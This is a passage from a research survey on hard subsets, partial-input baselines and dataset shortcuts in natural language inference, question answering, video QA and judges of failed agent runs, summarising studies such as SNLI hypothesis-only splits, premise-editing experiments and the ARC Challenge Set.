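Items with doubtful labels are a problem even when no annotator has made a mistake. *MERGE* (2025), which tests inference models on reworded SNLI and MultiNLI problems, looked at the 30 original problems that every model got wrong, 16 of them from SNLI. In 66% of the 30, the human annotators disagreed a lot. In one, a man and a woman sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel". Three out of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people who sign books have usually written them. But the premise doesn't show that the book is their latest, or even that it is a novel, so neutral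 is at least as good an answer. A hypothesis-only classifier could well choose neutral too, since added details like "latest" are common in hypotheses with that label. The item would then enter the hard subset, where a careful full-input model would be marked wrong for answering "neutral".

There is better evidence that filtering collects such items, although it comes from filters that use both sentences. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied AFLite, the algorithm that Herlihy and Rudinger used on MedNLI, to the validation sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, basing the filter on each of 18 pretrained models in turn. Annotators agreed less on the surviving items when the model behind the filter was stronger. Their agreement was high on the items removed in the first round, whichever model was used. With one of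 the strongest filters, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI items, though most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering.

Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. Their results also don't transfer directly to hard subsets, because a full-input filter removes items that are easy for any reason, which is bound to leave a higher proportion of ambiguous or mislabeled ones. A hypothesis-only classifier selects for such items only indirectly, as the illustration shows. SNLI's individual annotations are public, so comparing annotator agreement on the easy and hard items would take an afternoon, but there seems to be no published comparison.

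*VariErr NLI* (2024) has a way to separate mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion, which agreement alone wouldn't do. Annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label, then judged in a second round whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. For the hypothesis "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5", two annotators had chosen neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Only the two who chose neutral still thought their own explanations made sense, and *VariErr NLI* counts the other two labels as errors. Doing the same for a few hundred easy and hard SNLI items would replace the assumed 5% with a measured rate.

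The hard items might also require more difficult inferences. Gururangan and colleagues warned that easy items contain real inference, such as knowing that a dog is an animal. They found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The label of a short, vague hypothesis of this kind is easy to guess from its form, and also easy for a model to verify using the premise.

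The limited evidence suggests that this effect is small. Vu and colleagues tagged each item in a random sample with the kinds of inference it involves. Hypotheses that make the premise more general made up 26% of the hard items and 31% of the whole sample, and BiMPM got 93% of the hard ones right. Hypotheses that add details made up 32% of both, and BiMPM got 58% of the hard ones right. Even if added details replaced all five missing points of generalizations, BiMPM's score would fall by less than two points, whereas it actually falls by 14 points between the full test set and the hard subset. These tags are crude, though, and two items of the same kind can differ a lot in difficulty.

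Comparing the three labels doesn't separate the explanations either:

| Gold label | Annotator agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Hypothesis-only LSTM, hard items | BiMPM, all test items | BiMPM, hard items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | 0.72 | 31.3% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Contradiction | 0.77 | 25.3% | 86.3% | 77.6% |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 20.2% | 82.8% | 59.4% |

The agreement figures come from Bowman and colleagues' validation of SNLI, and the accuracies from Vu and colleagues. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Like GPT-4o, BiMPM loses the most accuracy on neutral items. Doubtful labels and misleading cues could explain this loss equally well, because annotators agree least on neutral items and the hypothesis-only LSTM falls furthest below chance on them.

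### Rewriting the premise

Easy and hard subsets contain different items, so a cleaner test than comparing them is to keep the hypothesis, along with its cues, and change the premise to make the cues predict the wrong label.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited premises by hand. They started from SNLI test items that a simple classifier already got right, either RoBERTa trained on hypotheses alone or a fastText model that treats both sentences as a bag of words and short phrases. In one item, the premise describes a little girl in a green field walking an ox, and the hypothesis says that she is riding her ox in a desert. The edited premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

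There are six ways to change one of the three labels into another, and the researchers edited 50 items for each. One of them wrote the edits, and the other labeled the results without seeing either the old label or the intended one. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.78. They then tested a RoBERTa-base model that had trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. These are its accuracies on the edited items:

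| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Srikanth and Rudinger summarize accuracy as consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa got only 21 of the 50 neutral items that become entailments right (42%). Even with a margin of error of about 14 points, that is much worse than for the other five label changes. Neutral hypotheses tend to add a purpose or detail, and perhaps RoBERTa has learned to treat such additions as neutral even when the edited premise confirms them. Some of the edited premises may also not quite establish every detail.

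RoBERTa averages 73% over the six cells, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. The bag-of-words model scored 16% on the edited items, so the old cues did point to the wrong answers. Since RoBERTa overcame them most of the time, it clearly uses the premise. But the "they don't" in the paper's title is too strong, because RoBERTa's error rate on these items is about three times its usual rate.

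The result is close to RoBERTa-base's 75.8% on the HypoNLI hard set, where every item also contains a strong cue for a wrong label.

Another 300 edited items came from a related task in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more likely or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, a third sentence saying that he is browsing a menu makes the hypothesis less likely. The researchers kept the third sentence and edited the hypothesis so that the answer flipped. RoBERTa scored 76% in one direction and 75% in the other, only six or seven points below its 82% on the unedited test set. Guessing would give 50%.

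### Swapping in a random premise

Editing by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a cruder version of the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took items that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction, replaced the premise with one from another random item, and ran the model again. They repeated this with five random premises per item. Two unrelated sentences should be labeled neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. The share of answers that change is the model's "attentiveness".

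The results depend heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small two-label inference dataset whose hypotheses reveal little about the label, the models changed 97% to 100% of their answers. On MultiNLI they changed between 46.9% and 81.8%. The 46.9% came from a model that had barely learned the task (60.9% accuracy), but even good models often kept their answer. DeBERTa-large, which got 91.3% of ordinary MultiNLI items right, still kept its answer for 31% of random premises.

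Surprisingly, the larger version of a model usually did worse:

| Model family | Accuracy on MultiNLI, base / large | Attentiveness on MultiNLI, base / large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 83.5% / 86.3% | 74.6% / 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 86.8% / 90.1% | 73.4% / 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 90.0% / 91.3% | 78.8% / 68.6% |
| T5 | 85.8% / 89.3% | 81.3% / 71.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 86.1% / 90.4% | 81.8% / 77.1% |

The only exception is T5-1.1, whose base version barely learned the task. On the MultiNLI hard subset, by contrast, RoBERTa-large scores almost four points higher than RoBERTa-base. If both tests measured the same reliance on the hypothesis, they should at least show the same model relying on it more.

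The fallback idea from earlier is one way to reconcile them. A random premise has no bearing on the hypothesis, so a model has only the hypothesis to go on. It could follow the cues in that situation and still make good use of a relevant premise. The test would then show what a model does when the premise is useless, which is rarely the case on a hard subset.

GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) shows the same conflict between accuracy and attentiveness. With no examples in its prompt, its accuracy on MultiNLI was 53.7% and its attentiveness was 92.9%. With nine examples, its accuracy rose to 77.4% but its attentiveness fell to 62.0%. But a model can score high on both. Flan-T5-XL with no examples had 89.5% accuracy and 98.9% attentiveness. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises, labeled neutral, to T5-large's training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its accuracy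 stayed at 89.3%. Since the added pairs look just like the test pairs, this may only have taught T5 to recognize mismatched sentences.

A strong partial-input baseline was a poor predictor of how full-input models behave. On SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, the "question-only" baselines scored up to 98.5%, yet every full-input model changed at least 97.6% of its answers when given a random passage. These baselines also saw a random passage, into which the researchers had inserted the correct answer, and the answer probably stood out. On VQA 2.0, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the vision-language model BLIP changed 89.6% of its answers when given a random question but only 65.1% when given a random photograph.

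The test has two limitations. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model would do very well just by looking for words shared by the two sentences, because random pairs share few words. The test also leaves out every item that the model originally labeled neutral, so it can't detect the weakness that stands out in Srikanth and Rudinger's table, where RoBERTa keeps predicting neutral.

The two studies also share no dataset. Elazar and colleagues wanted to include SNLI but dropped it when they found that neutral was the right label for only 35 of 50 random pairs. SNLI's captions are so alike that a random premise often seems to describe the same person doing something incompatible, which makes the pair a contradiction. RoBERTa may depend on the hypothesis more after training on MultiNLI than after training on SNLI, or the tests may measure different things. Training length also differed,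 with ten passes through the data in one study and two in the other.

### An audit of judges for failed agent runs

The most thorough test of this kind comes from a different field, the study of why AI agents fail at long tasks. When an agent fails, developers can ask a language model, called a judge, to find the step that went wrong in the log. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) checked whether benchmarks for such judges reward finding the mistake or spotting some cue that gives it away. One of its measures, residual accuracy, is the judge's accuracy on the logs that a partial-input baseline gets wrong, which is the same as a score on a hard subset.

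They tie it to overall accuracy with a simple identity. Let *G* (gains) be the share of all items that the judge gets right and the baseline gets wrong, and let *L* (losses) be the share for which it is the other way around. Items that both get right count equally toward both accuracies, so they cancel out:

$$\text{accuracy of judge} - \text{accuracy of baseline} = G - L$$

A hard subset contains only examples the baseline gets wrong, so it shows a model's gains over the baseline but not its losses. For DAM on SNLI, the gains are 0.330 × 69.4, or 22.9% of the test set, and the losses are 0.670 × 7.6, or 5.1%. The difference of 17.8 points matches DAM's lead over fastText, apart from rounding.

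DAM's losses are small, but a judge's can be as large as its gains. On AFTraj, a benchmark with 163 failed runs, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a word-counting classifier that sees one turn of the log at a time and so can't check it against anything. Each found the faulty turn in 82 runs, but they shared only 36 of these successes:

| | GPT-4.1 right | GPT-4.1 wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
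| Classifier right | 36 | 46 | 82 |
| Classifier wrong | 46 | 35 | 81 |

GPT-4.1 got 56.8% of the hard subset right (46 of 81), which consists of the runs the classifier got wrong, and 43.9% of the easy subset (36 of 82). With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but a likely reason is that the two subsets contain different mixes of errors. The benchmark's creators planted the error in 108 of the runs, and the agent made its own in the other 55. The classifier, which was trained on similar logs, was much better at finding planted errors (65.7%) than natural ones (20.0%), while GPT-4.1 was slightly better at natural ones (54.5%, compared with 48.1%). Natural errors make up a third of the benchmark but more than half of the hard subset, which probably raised GPT-4.1's score there.

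A judge's accuracy on the hard subset can also make it look better than it is. On 168 logs from a video-analysis agent, a rule that ignores the contents of the log and always blames the last step is right 123 times. GPT-4.1 got 27 of the other 45 right, which is 60% accuracy on the hard subset. But it also missed 39 of the errors that the rule finds, so its overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower than the rule's.

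Sometimes a partial-input baseline gets every item right, which leaves no hard subset. For 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, a classifier that sees one step at a time picked the faulty step every time. An even simpler rule, picking the last step with any written reasoning, was right in 310 cases. The rule works because the benchmark's creators planted each error by adding an extra instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and the later steps contain no written reasoning. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors, while two small Qwen models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found 99.7% to 100%. The simple rule leaves one hard item and the classifier leaves none, so accuracy on the hard subset can't show whether the Qwen models learned to find mistakes or to find where the reasoning stops.

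Xu and Gao tested this by moving the cue and leaving the mistake where it was. They had another language model write plausible reasoning for all the empty steps, so that the reasoning ran to the end of the log, at step 30. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. The fine-tuned models lost far more, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model dropping 98 to 99 points and the 8-billion-parameter model 31 to 36, depending on the training run.

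Adding text to a log could make the task harder for any judge, so the researchers ran controls. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 4.5 points lower with the new reasoning. The one-step classifier, whose input doesn't show where the reasoning stops, scored 9.0 points lower. In another control, the researchers added one generic sentence to each step. The sentence didn't lower the fine-tuned models' scores when it came before the error, but it lowered them by 1.3 to 59.2 points when it came after.

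This is a more direct test than anything on SNLI, because the log still contains the same mistake and the right answer stays the same. The equivalent for natural language inference would be to reword a hypothesis so that it loses its giveaway words but keeps its meaning. The result would still depend on which answers were counted. When the reasoning ran on to step 30, at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to that step. Most of the wrong answers were elsewhere after the error, so counting only the answers that followed the cue would have made these models look almost independent of it.

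## Which shortcuts remain in the items a baseline gets wrong?

A hypothesis-only classifier can miss an item because the hypothesis contains no useful cue, or because the classifier never learned to use the cue that is there. Either way, the item goes into the hard subset, where a model that has learned more may still find a shortcut. The classifier also never receives the premise, so its failure doesn't show whether the item contains patterns that span both sentences.

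Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, make this precise with the example of encryption. Encrypting a sentence removes none of the information it contains about its label, but a model that can't decrypt it can no longer use that information. They therefore measure information relative to a family of models *V*, such as everything one can get by fine-tuning BERT:

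$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_V(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, for the best model in the family *V* without input, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the model is given the input *X*. With three equally common labels, $H_V(Y)$ is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A hypothesis-only score at chance level suggests that the hypotheses contain almost no information that models in *V* can use. Another family might extract more from the same hypotheses, and the score does not involve the premise.

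### New cues created by removal

Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing contradictions with "no" creates a new cue, and this applies to training data as well. They had considered dropping the easy examples from the training set, but a model trained on the rest would learn that examples with "no" are not contradictions.

Whether a shortcut remains depends largely on how many examples are removed. In the earlier example of 100 hypotheses with "is sleeping", removing all 86 contradictions made the phrase a perfect sign that the label was not contradiction. If the other 14 are split evenly between neutral and entailment, removing only 79 contradictions leaves seven hypotheses for each label, and the phrase no longer predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues suggest this kind of balancing as a better solution than elimination, but a split based on a classifier's errors isn't designed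 to achieve it.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding, so with three labels each word should appear with each label a third of the time. They point out that filtering can also remove a word altogether. Nearly every SNLI hypothesis with "nobody" is a contradiction, so a filter that drops predictable examples leaves hardly any that contain the word.

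Filtering doesn't always make shortcuts worse. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI's training data that an earlier project had selected by how much a model's confidence in the gold label varied during training. After they balanced the labels, far fewer words were significantly associated with a label in this subset than in a random sample of the same size. But the model used for selection was given both sentences, so the result may not hold for a hypothesis-only split.

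### Labels that neither sentence gives away

Even perfect balance for every word would not be enough, as Feng and colleagues showed with two artificial versions of SNLI.

The simpler dataset contains three copies of every item. Each copy has a different label, and the name of that label replaces the premise. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" therefore appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer to all three copies because its input is the same, so its accuracy is always 33.3%. Its hard subset would contain the other two thirds of the items, and a full-input model that read only the label name in the premise would score 100% on them.

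A premise-only baseline shows whether a dataset's premises give away the label. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI premises alone and found almost no usable information about the label. This is expected, since workers wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels under every premise.

The other version defeats a premise-only baseline too. Feng and colleagues add a code word to each sentence, A, C or E to the premise and B, D or F to the hypothesis, and the two code words together determine the label:

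| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each column contains every label once. A classifier that finds B in the hypothesis knows only that the item could be an entailment, a contradiction or a neutral pair, with equal probability. The same holds for each row, so A in the premise is no help by itself either. But every cell has a single label, so a model with both words is always right. In symbols, for a label *y*, a premise word *p* and a hypothesis word *h*,

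$$P(y \mid p) = P(y \mid h) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad P(y \mid p, h) = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

In the table, the premise words are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and so are the hypothesis words. The label depends on the hypothesis number minus the premise number, with 3 added if the difference is negative. A result of 0 means entailment, 1 means neutral and 2 means contradiction.

With only these nine pairs as the dataset, any hypothesis-only classifier gets three right and six wrong. Those six are the hard subset, and a model that has memorized the table gets all of them right without understanding a word of English. The dataset also meets the requirement of Gardner and colleagues perfectly. (In the version with ordinary SNLI sentences attached, the usual cues are still in the hypotheses, so a hypothesis-only classifier would presumably still score around 70%. It just couldn't use the code.)

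Genuine inference, like a code split across the premise and hypothesis, depends on both parts. "The young boy is crying" can't be entailed or contradicted without a premise. A partial-input baseline is given only one part, so it can't detect either the code or the inference, or tell them apart.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing a dataset to remove some shortcuts can leave others. In their toy sentiment dataset, the reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still score 100% by memorizing the four word pairs, but it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

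Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can remove the task along with the shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky's other example is the XOR function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the output by itself. Balancing the pairs means adding each of the four input pairs again with the opposite output, and then no model can do better than 50%. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would be useful for real datasets.

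### One noun from the premise

Nobody writes code words into a real dataset, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a cross-sentence pattern in SNLI itself. They trained a BERT classifier on the hypothesis plus one word of the premise, its last noun, and compared it with the usual two versions:

| Input | Accuracy on SNLI |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
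| Hypothesis and whole premise | 88.3% |

They describe the improvement as solving 15% of the hard examples, which comes from dividing the gain by the hypothesis-only model's error rate:

$$\frac{74.6 - 70.1}{100 - 70.1} = \frac{4.5}{29.9} \approx 15\%$$

The hard examples here are those their own BERT model missed, not the published subset that Gururangan and colleagues selected with fastText. The 4.5 points gained from one noun are about a quarter of the 18.2 points that BERT gains from the whole premise.

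The 15% is a net figure. The model with the noun probably got some items wrong that the hypothesis-only model had got right, and each of those cancels out a hard item it solved. If it lost 2% of the easy items, for example, it must have solved 19.7% of the hard ones. Counting only the hard items solved wouldn't necessarily be better, because retraining the same hypothesis-only model would also fix some errors by luck and introduce others. These changes mostly cancel out in the net figure.

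For the smiling boy and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra noun is "camera". With the hypothesis alone, the training examples closest to it in BERT's representation were about boys who were crying, and BERT answered "entailment". With "camera" added, the closest examples mostly paired premises about children smiling at cameras with hypotheses that they were crying, and BERT answered "contradiction". In another item, a boy plays with his toy train, and the hypothesis is that he is playing with toys. Adding "train" changed BERT's answer from wrong to right in the same way.

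Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artifact because the noun seems useless to a human reader, but I'm not sure it is entirely useless.

 

People usually smile for cameras, so someone told only that the premise ends in "camera" might reasonably bet against a crying boy.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) classifies features by their necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how likely the label is to change if the feature changes. Sufficiency is how likely the feature is to produce the label when it is added to another example. A feature that is low on both is irrelevant. Negation words are often necessary but not sufficient, so a good model has to use them together with other information in the input.

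By this test the nouns in both examples are irrelevant. A boy smiling at a crowd isn't crying either, and a boy with a toy car is still playing with toys. But other last nouns do matter. In the example from SNLI's instructions, "There are animals outdoors" follows from two dogs running through a field, but it wouldn't if they were running through a kitchen. So the 4.5 points probably come from both irrelevant nouns and partial evidence, and Feng and colleagues don't report the proportions. Even partial evidence can serve as a shortcut. A model that answers "contradiction" on the basis of "crying" and "camera" would give the same answer if the premise said the boy was crying at the camera.

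### Other patterns across both parts

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several altered versions of SNLI and measured the usable information in each. These are the averages for each label, in bits:

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Premise and hypothesis, words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
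| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

Shuffling the words removes only about 6% of the information. A model that can't tell a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog could therefore do well on SNLI, and a hypothesis-only baseline wouldn't reveal this weakness. The words shared by the premise and hypothesis are informative too, but some of their information must overlap with the hypothesis-only row, since they also appear in the hypothesis. The table doesn't show how much they add beyond that row.

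A rule that labels a hypothesis as an entailment when all its words appear in the premise would be right about 96% of the time, given the rates that Gururangan and colleagues found and equally common labels. The rule applies to only 3% of items, but no hypothesis-only classifier can learn it. Visual question answering has similar rules that combine a word in the question with an object in the picture.

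Filtering out items that models can answer from some partial inputs can leave shortcuts in others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, filtered and repaired medical multiple-choice questions until models scored only 5.2% without the image and 12.3% with just the answer options. Yet models given the image and options without the question scored 28.5%, about the same as the 26.6% they scored with the full input. These models may still be using the skill the benchmark is meant to test, because if the options are four diseases, the question is probably which one the image shows. But the full-input score is weak evidence that models read the question, and Wang and colleagues describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

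### Cues that the baseline had not learned

A shortcut can also survive in the part of the input that the baseline saw. On SNLI, RoBERTa scores higher overall than fastText from the hypothesis alone, so it must get some of fastText's hard items right. Some of the remaining cues are weak links between common words and labels, such as "for" and "to" with neutral. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model only single words, the words most strongly linked to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than weakly linked words did. In a hard item, such a cue may point to the right label while stronger ones mislead fastText.

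Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger gap with questions about video. They used clips from Something-Something v2, a dataset of short videos of simple actions. Each question offers descriptions that differ only in what happens over time, such as covering a cup and uncovering it, so answering should require watching the clip.

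Before any fine-tuning, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered each question three times without the video, with the options in a new order each time. The researchers removed the items it got right all three times, which were 10.4% of the training items (leaving 56,922) and 10.7% of the evaluation items (leaving 8,016).

The rule is lenient, since an item that the model answers correctly 80% of the time has a 49% chance of staying in (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). Still, the model scored 19.3% without the video on the remaining evaluation items, below the 25.7% expected from guessing.

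The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the filtered training items, with the video included, and tested it with and without video. They also tested it on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and more freely worded options, which they had filtered in the same way:

| Benchmark | With video, before / after | Text only, before / after | Text-only chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
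| Something-Something v2 | 49.1% / 89.6% | 19.3% / 49.8% | 25.7% |
| Perception Test | 61.1% / 61.1% | 21.3% / 38.3% | 33.3% |

On Something-Something v2, the fine-tuned model could answer half the questions without the video, even though the filter had removed the questions that the original model could reliably answer without it. Accuracy without the video had already risen a lot after one pass through the data, and with only 1,000 training items. Six other models also gained at least 20 points.

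The 17-point rise on Perception Test overstates the fine-tuned model's improvement, because filtering had pushed the original model 12 points below chance. Random guessing would also have raised the score by 12 points, and the fine-tuned model scores only five points above chance. It wasn't simply guessing, though, because its uncertainty over the options fell from 82% to 33% of the maximum. It had become confident in answers that were right only slightly more often than random guesses.

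Fine-tuning did change accuracy with video on five other benchmarks, raising it on four and lowering it on one. The shortcut probably held accuracy down on Perception Test, since accuracy reached 64.3% when the researchers changed the training to suppress the shortcut.

Shin and colleagues don't identify the cues. Shuffling the options during training made almost no difference, so the cues are probably in the wording. Some may come from how the researchers built the questions. Eight of the 16 groups of actions had only two descriptions, so they added two options that were never correct. A model that learned to ignore those and guessed among the rest would score about 36% on the evaluation items. That is well above chance but far short of 49.8%, so there must be other cues. Fine-tuning on two datasets with freely written questions also raised text-only accuracy, by 8 and 12 points.

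The filter missed these shortcuts because its model was never trained on these questions. The model's earlier training gave it general information about cups and hands, but not about which descriptions tend to be correct in this dataset. The researchers skipped the third of the four steps for a partial-input baseline, which is to train a new model on the reduced input.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that a model not trained on a benchmark can be a misleading baseline. Without images or video, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2%) as on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5%), a benchmark about space and distance in videos of rooms. They then trained it on the text of four fifths of each benchmark and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every question had been tested. Training raised its score by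 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

Removing the predictable questions helped only partly. Brown and colleagues used answer statistics to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, but fine-tuning on similar questions still raised another model's score without video from 20.3 to 32.0, compared with 25.9 to 44.7 before the removal. They also warn that removing questions can create new patterns in the answers. Gururangan and colleagues gave a similar warning about the word "no".

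In both the SNLI test and the video test, a model found shortcuts in items that a more limited model had gotten wrong. But the remedies differ. Training the filtering model on the questions and options would probably have exposed many of the video cues. The fastText split of SNLI already includes a training step, but no amount of training will let a hypothesis-only classifier use "camera", because that word is in the premise.

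To find patterns like that, someone has to guess which pieces of the input might work together and train a baseline on them, as Feng and colleagues did with the last noun. A successful guess shows only that the shortcut exists. A full-input model may not use it, as Srikanth and Rudinger argue about hypothesis-only baselines. There are also too many combinations to try them all. Feng and colleagues remark that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

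## How are hard subsets built for text question answering?

A question-answering item can have three parts (a passage, a question and a set of answer options), while a natural language inference item has only two, so question answering offers more choices about what to hide. Researchers have built baselines that omit one or two of these parts, and each choice leaves a different hard subset. The best-known hard subset in question answering, the ARC Challenge Set, comes from baselines that receive the whole item.

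### Hiding the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained existing models on five benchmarks after destroying the information in one part of each item. Their question-only models got a random or meaningless passage, and their passage-only models got a random question. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | Task | Everything | Question only | Passage only |
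| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bAbI, task 3 | questions about computer-generated stories | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| Children's Book Test | fill in a missing preposition | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | fill in a missing name in the news | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | fill in a missing name, with all names made anonymous | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | find the answer in a Wikipedia passage | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

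Kaushik and Lipton did not split the benchmarks, but their scores show how large the hard subsets would be. Removing the items that the question-only baseline answers correctly would leave 43% of the preposition items and 99.4% of SQuAD. The story seems to be no help in predicting the prepositions, presumably because a missing preposition depends mostly on the sentence around it.

The SQuAD figure depends on what replaces the passage. Kaushik and Lipton used random words and scattered the answers to all the relevant questions among them, so the model couldn't tell which answer went with which question. Inserting only the correct answer, as Elazar and colleagues did in their SQuAD 2.0 baselines, could leave the hard subset almost empty.

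### Two words of the question

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) split 12 datasets into easy and hard subsets. They based the splits on two ways of finding an answer without much reading. One is to look for the right type of answer. For a SQuAD question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' email, the system needed only the word "when" from the question, because the passage contained a single date. The other is to look in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

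Their rule counts a question as hard if a system that reads the passage but only the first two words of the question scores zero on it, and if the correct answer lies outside the passage sentence most similar to the question. Only the first condition involves a partial-input baseline. The second can be checked without a model, but it requires the gold answer.

The scores below are F1 for the first five datasets, Rouge-L (a measure of overlap with a reference answer) for the next two, and accuracy for the rest.

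| Dataset | Hard share | Score, all questions | Score, hard questions | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 15.7% | 77.2 | 45.2 | – |
| AddSent | 25.4% | 50.4 | 23.4 | – |
| NewsQA | 30.0% | 56.4 | 40.9 | – |
| TriviaQA | 59.8% | 49.3 | 32.5 | – |
| QAngaroo | 36.9% | 49.3 | 2.6 | – |
| MS MARCO | 12.5% | 36.4 | 15.4 | – |
| NarrativeQA | 28.2% | 43.7 | 39.6 | – |
| MCTest | 62.4% | 34.3 | 4.3 | 25 |
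| RACE | 58.8% | 42.7 | 23.5 | 25 |
| MCScript | 27.1% | 75.5 | 28.7 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 53.9% | 43.9 | 20.6 | 25 |
| ARC Challenge | 66.4% | 30.1 | 15.6 | 25 |

(The shares for the two ARC sets can't be quite right. In both, the hard share is slightly larger than the share of questions whose answer lies outside the most similar sentence, which the rule doesn't allow.)

On all five multiple-choice datasets, scores on the hard subset are below chance because the same kind of system is used to select the hard questions and is then evaluated on them. On MCTest, the system scored 34.3% with the whole question and 33.9% with only two words of it, so it hardly used the rest. On the hard questions it mostly repeated its wrong answers and scored 4.3%, which is poor evidence that the questions are difficult. The selection rule also doesn't correct for lucky guesses.

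Sugawara and colleagues also examined 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset by hand, without knowing which were which. In 10 of the 12 datasets, the hard questions more often required outside knowledge, and in 10 they more often required combining several sentences. So these hard questions probably are more demanding, partly because the sentence rule removes questions that a reader could answer by matching words. The evidence for a similar difference in SNLI is weak.

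Some of the hard questions are flawed. Four of the 30 hard SQuAD questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the 30 easy ones. In ARC Easy, the supplied text didn't contain the answer to nine hard questions and one easy one. Sugawara and colleagues say they don't intend their hard questions as a new benchmark, because the filtering may create new biases.

### ARC: two solvers that see everything

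ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of 7,787 multiple-choice questions from school science exams, mostly for children aged 8 to 13. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) divides them into a Challenge Set of 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong and an Easy Set of the other 5,197.

The retrieval solver searches a collection of web text, using the question plus one option at a time as the query. It picks the option whose best-matching sentence gets the highest search score. The co-occurrence solver uses the same collection to compute the pointwise mutual information between phrases in the question and phrases in each option, based on how often they occur within ten words of each other. It picks the option with the highest average pointwise mutual information.

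Both solvers correctly choose "pressure" when asked which property of air a barometer measures, because the web contains many sentences like "Air pressure is measured with a barometer." Both fail when asked which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the collection says this in similar words, and "mineral" often occurs near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

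Both solvers see the question and all the options, so the Challenge Set isn't a hard subset in the strict sense. The solvers are weak because of their method, and the selection rule doesn't test whether the options alone give away the answer.

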